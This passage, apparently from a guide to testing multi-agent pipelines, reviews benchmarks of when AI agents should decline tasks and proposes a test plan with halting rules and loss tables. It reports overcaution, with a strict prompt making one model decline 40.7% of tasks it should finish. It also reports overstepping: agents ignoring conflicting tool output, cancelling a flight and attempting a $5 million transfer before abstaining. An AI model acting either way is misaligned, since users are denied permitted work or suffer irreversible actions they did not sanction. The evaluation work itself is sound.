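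Seventeen models attempted every task once. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired accuracy at 59.5%, effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average paired accuracy was 45.7%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have finished, but only 59.1% of the tasks they should have declined.

An agent's ability to finish a task was almost unrelated to its ability to decline the task's twin. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90.5% of the tasks it should finish and 65.4% of those it should decline. If the two results were independent, it would get both tasks right in 59.2% of pairs, which is almost exactly its actual score. The models were also no better at declining tasks that involved changing something than tasks that asked for a report (58.5% compared with 61.8%), so a developer can't count on an agent to be more careful when a task involves a payment.

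The score depended heavily on the reason for declining:

| Reason the agent should decline | Average paired accuracy |
|---|---|
| The tools can't do what the task requires | 67% |
| A necessary tool keeps failing | 56% |
| A risk appears during the work | 55% |
| The request lacks a necessary detail | 51% |
| The request has several possible meanings | 39% |
| The action has serious consequences that the user may not have considered | 36% |
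| The requirements contradict one another | 33% |
| The evidence conflicts | 28% |

The two hardest categories both involve contradictions. Conflicting evidence includes sources that disagree with each other, like the two revenue figures, and sources that disagree with the request. The best model in that category got only 40% of pairs right. The agents usually handled the version without a conflict correctly, but failed the pair by continuing in the version with one.

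In one of these tasks, an agent had to match peaks in a user's heart rate to locations. The location log put the user in two places about seven kilometres apart within ten minutes, which is impossible on foot. None of the models whose runs the researchers examined flagged the contradiction. Some called a verification tool that compared only the timestamps, and treated its result as confirming the locations too.

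### Seeing the problem and continuing

In three categories (tool failures, conflicting evidence and emerging risks), the agent can learn of the problem only from a tool's output. The researchers identified where that output appeared in each run. In 74% of the failures, the agent had received that output and went ahead anyway. In 23% it never came across the problem, and in 3% it acted before the problem was visible.

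The researchers conclude that most of these are failures of compliance rather than awareness. That goes a little too far, because a model can receive information in a tool's output without recognizing what it means, as in the heart-rate task.

In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) changed tasks from a benchmark of terminal work so that the agent could not properly complete them, then directly measured whether it recognized this. For example, a task might ask the agent to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. They scored each run in stages, checking whether the agent identified the obstacle, avoided inventing a result, formally abandoned the task and gave the right reason.

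GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks (84.4%) but passed every stage in only 26 (40.6%), so recognition was the smaller problem, at least for this model. Both studies support the earlier advice to let code block the dependent steps once a problem is flagged.

### Four ways to end a task that should be declined

*AgentAbstain* classifies each attempt at a task to decline by what the agent did and what it told the user:

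| Outcome | Did the agent go ahead? | Did it tell the user it was declining? | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful abstention | No | Yes | 59.9% |
| Silent stop | No | No | 17.8% |
| No abstention | Yes | No | 19.7% |
| Abstention after acting | Yes | Yes | 2.6% |

The benchmark counts a silent stop as a failure. Even if it counted every silent stop as a success, the best paired accuracy would rise only to 74.7%.

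Abstaining after acting is the rarest outcome and the most dangerous, because the agent tells the user that it held back. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. On tasks that involved an action, GPT-5.1 acted before abstaining in 10.1% of runs where it should have declined. A test that checked only the final message would have passed those runs.

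The log should include attempted actions as well as completed ones. Three models tried to transfer $5 million from an account that held less than $5,000, and the payment failed only because the balance was too low. A test that checked only the account afterwards would have recorded no harm.

### How much weight the scores can bear

Each model ran each task once. When the researchers ran the whole set three times with two of the models, the outcome varied on 16.2% of the tasks that agents should decline for GPT-5.5 and 37.3% for Kimi K2.5. Paired accuracy moved by no more than 3.3 points because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. The overall scores are therefore fairly stable, but one run is weak evidence of how an agent will handle a particular conflict.

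The judge was also one of the 17 models, and its prompt stated which behaviour the task was meant to elicit, but it still agreed with the majority of human annotators on 274 of 280 responses. The program around the model, often called a harness, causes more variation. Moving Kimi K2.5 to a different harness raised its paired accuracy from 33.5% to 45.4%.

The biggest limitation for a pipeline is that every test involved a single agent, so the results can't show whether a worker's warning reaches the lead or whether the lead passes it on. Newer models have also replaced many of the 17 tested.

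### Luo, Wen and Wang's benchmark, and newer models

*Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026), another benchmark developed at about the same time, adapted existing tests of web shopping, terminal work and question answering so that some tasks became impossible. These tasks failed because the request was too vague or rested on a false premise, or because the environment lacked an item or prerequisite that the task needed. The benchmark measured whether agents stopped and how quickly.

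In both benchmarks, agents often carried on when they should have stopped. *AgentAbstain* measures how quickly agents stop, but only in runs where the agent correctly stopped after a problem appeared in a tool's output. In those runs, agents made an average of 0.5 to 2.7 further tool calls before stopping, depending on the model, so agents that do stop tend to stop fairly soon.

The same three researchers then joined a larger team to test newer models. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair make the same request, but a change in the environment makes one of them impossible. The team ran 20 models in a basic harness and in one that an automated process had improved using failures on separate training tasks. In the example they describe, the process added steps that compare evidence across sources, check interacting requirements together before an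 important action, and verify authorization.

| Model | Declined correctly, basic harness | Pairs correct, basic harness | Pairs correct, improved harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.7% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.7% | 48.3% | 70.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.3% | 48.3% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.0% | 38.3% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 35.0% | 48.3% |

Scores on the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, but both tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. It led the July benchmark with 59.5% but scored only 35.0% on this one, so the pairs in this one are probably harder, and GPT-6 Astra's 70.0% looks like real progress. Progress isn't uniform, though, since Claude Opus 5 did only slightly better than Gemini. This benchmark may also favour OpenAI's models somewhat, because the researchers kept a feasible task only if GPT-5.6 Sol could solve it.

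The improved harness raised paired accuracy for every model, but it roughly doubled the median cost of a run across the 14 models whose costs the researchers analysed. GPT-5.6 Luna in the improved harness matched GPT-6 Astra in the basic one at about 15% of the cost. The results are good evidence that the harness matters. However, with only 60 pairs, the 95% interval for a score of 70% runs from about 57% to 80%, so the results are too imprecise to separate methods that differ by a few points. For example, a simpler way of generating the training tasks gave Luna a paired accuracy of 73.3%, two pairs more than the researchers' own method.

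### When more caution lowers the score

The easiest way to make an agent stop more often is to tell it to be careful. Both benchmarks tried this:

| Model and prompt | Tasks to decline | Tasks to finish | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual prompt | 44.0% | 91.7% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, strict prompt | 75.1% | 84.7% | 62.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, usual prompt | 79.0% | 76.1% | 59.1% |
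| Claude Opus 4.7, strict prompt | 92.9% | 56.4% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, usual prompt | 61.7% | 68.3% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, abstention prompt | 68.3% | 63.3% | 46.7% |

The strict prompt helped Gemini 3 Flash a great deal, because that model had been far too willing to act. Claude Opus 4.7 was already cautious. With the strict prompt, it declined 40.7% of the tasks it should have finished, up from 18.8%, and lost more pairs than it gained. (Luna's loss was a single pair.)

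A prompt can change how readily an agent stops without making it better at recognizing when to stop. *AgentAbstain* separates the two with a measure called *d*′:

*d*′ = *z*(share of tasks to decline that it declines) − *z*(share of tasks to finish that it declines)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Like *J*, *d*′ is zero if the agent declines both kinds of task equally often. The strict prompt raised *d*′ from 1.49 to 1.90 for Gemini 3 Flash, but only from 1.73 to 1.77 for Claude Opus 4.7, which had mostly just become more reluctant to act.

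Tuning a harness on only one side of the pairs carries the same risk. Chen and colleagues ran an automated search for a harness that would handle blocked retail tasks well. On new tasks, the selected harness and the original each handled 8 of 32 blocked requests correctly, but the selected harness completed only 9 of 32 feasible tasks, compared with 19 for the original. When the search rewarded both kinds of success, the resulting harness completed 19 feasible tasks and handled 10 blocked ones correctly. Each task ran only once, so the gain of two blocked tasks could be chance, but the loss of ten feasible ones is less likely to be.

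### A test plan for a pipeline

None of these benchmarks includes handoffs between agents, so a developer has to build a test for the actual pipeline. One way to do it is as follows:

1. Choose the handoffs to test. In the revenue report, these could be from the workers to the lead, from the lead to the writer, and from the writer to the tool that emails the bank.
2. Plant a conflict in the source files for some pairs, as in the document-review experiment described earlier. For others, insert a correct flag directly at the chosen handoff.
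3. Build a matched control for each case, and write down the right response to both versions before running them.
4. Replace payments and other irreversible actions with simulated tools that record every attempt.
5. Run each version several times, then score the action log and the final output.

A developer can plant conflicts in the files to test the whole system, including whether it detects them, or insert a flag to test only how the pipeline responds once a conflict has been flagged. If the pipeline halts on 90% of the inserted flags but only 30% of the planted conflicts, the developer should work on the checks and the workers' reports. If it halts on 30% of both, improving the checks won't help much, because the pipeline continues past most flags.

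The test should include two kinds of control. In one, the files agree, so there is nothing to flag. In the other, they disagree but the result is the same either way, as when the bank requires a margin of 10%. Without the second kind, a pipeline that halts at every mismatch could get a perfect score. It is also best to edit the same file in both versions, since otherwise the pipeline might react to a clumsy edit instead of the contradiction.

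The test should produce at least five measures:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Missed halts | Share of runs that should have halted but didn't |
| False halts | Share of control runs that halted |
| Delay | Handoffs of affected work between the flag and the halt |
| Caveats delivered | Share of runs needing a caveat in which the final output contains an adequate one |
| Cost | Model calls, time and questions to people, averaged over all runs |

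The delay should count only work that depends on the disputed figure. A delay of zero means the program blocked the next dependent step as soon as the check flagged the contradiction. The log should also show any critical action attempted during the delay, because one handoff that leads to a payment is worse than five that only produce drafts.

The developer also needs separate pairs in which the right response is to continue with a caveat instead of halting. The caveat counts as delivered only if the output gives both conflicting figures and marks every result that depends on them. Halting on one of these pairs is also a failure, even though it is the more cautious response.

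If the harness is supposed to enforce the halt, the test should credit it when it does. Chen and colleagues withheld that credit because they wanted to measure the agent. In one of their conditions, the harness wrote the notice of abandonment in 53 of 64 runs and the agent wrote none. A developer who only needs the pipeline to stop could count those 53 runs as successes, provided the harness doesn't also halt the controls.

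### A results table

Suppose a developer tests three halting rules on 100 pairs of runs. Each pair has one run that should halt and one control that should finish, and every control that doesn't halt finishes correctly. Suppose also that each rule's mistakes on the two runs in a pair are independent.

| | Halt on every flag | Halt only if the conflict changes the result | Never halt |
|---|---|---|---|
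| Conflict runs halted, out of 100 | 90 | 80 | 0 |
| Controls halted, out of 100 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Pairs handled correctly | 54 | 72 | 0 |
| Average loss in use, ordinary report | 10.0 | 5.4 | 10.0 |
| Average loss in use, irreversible payment | 19.0 | 23.4 | 100.0 |

Halting on every flag stops 130 of the 200 runs, compared with 90 for the more selective rule. It misses half as many conflicts but gets 18 fewer pairs right, because it stops more runs that should have finished.

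Paired accuracy gives equal weight to the two kinds of task, but the mix in actual use may be very different. The last two rows assume that 10% of real runs contain a conflict that should stop them. As in the earlier examples, a halt counts as a loss of 20, and a missed conflict as a loss of 100 in a report or 1,000 in a payment. For reports, halting on every flag is no better than never halting. For payments, it is the best of the three rules, even though it gets fewer pairs right than the selective rule. The developer should therefore use paired accuracy to check whether a rule can distinguish the two kinds of run, and expected loss to choose between rules.

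The precision of the rates in such a table depends on the number of runs behind them. The rates also need to come from pairs that nobody used to tune the rule, or the result could be as misleading as the retail search. *CaRT*, a method for teaching models when to stop gathering information, fine-tunes them on pairs of nearly identical runs, one in which stopping is right and one in which it isn't. A developer who trains an agent this way also has to set aside other pairs for the test.
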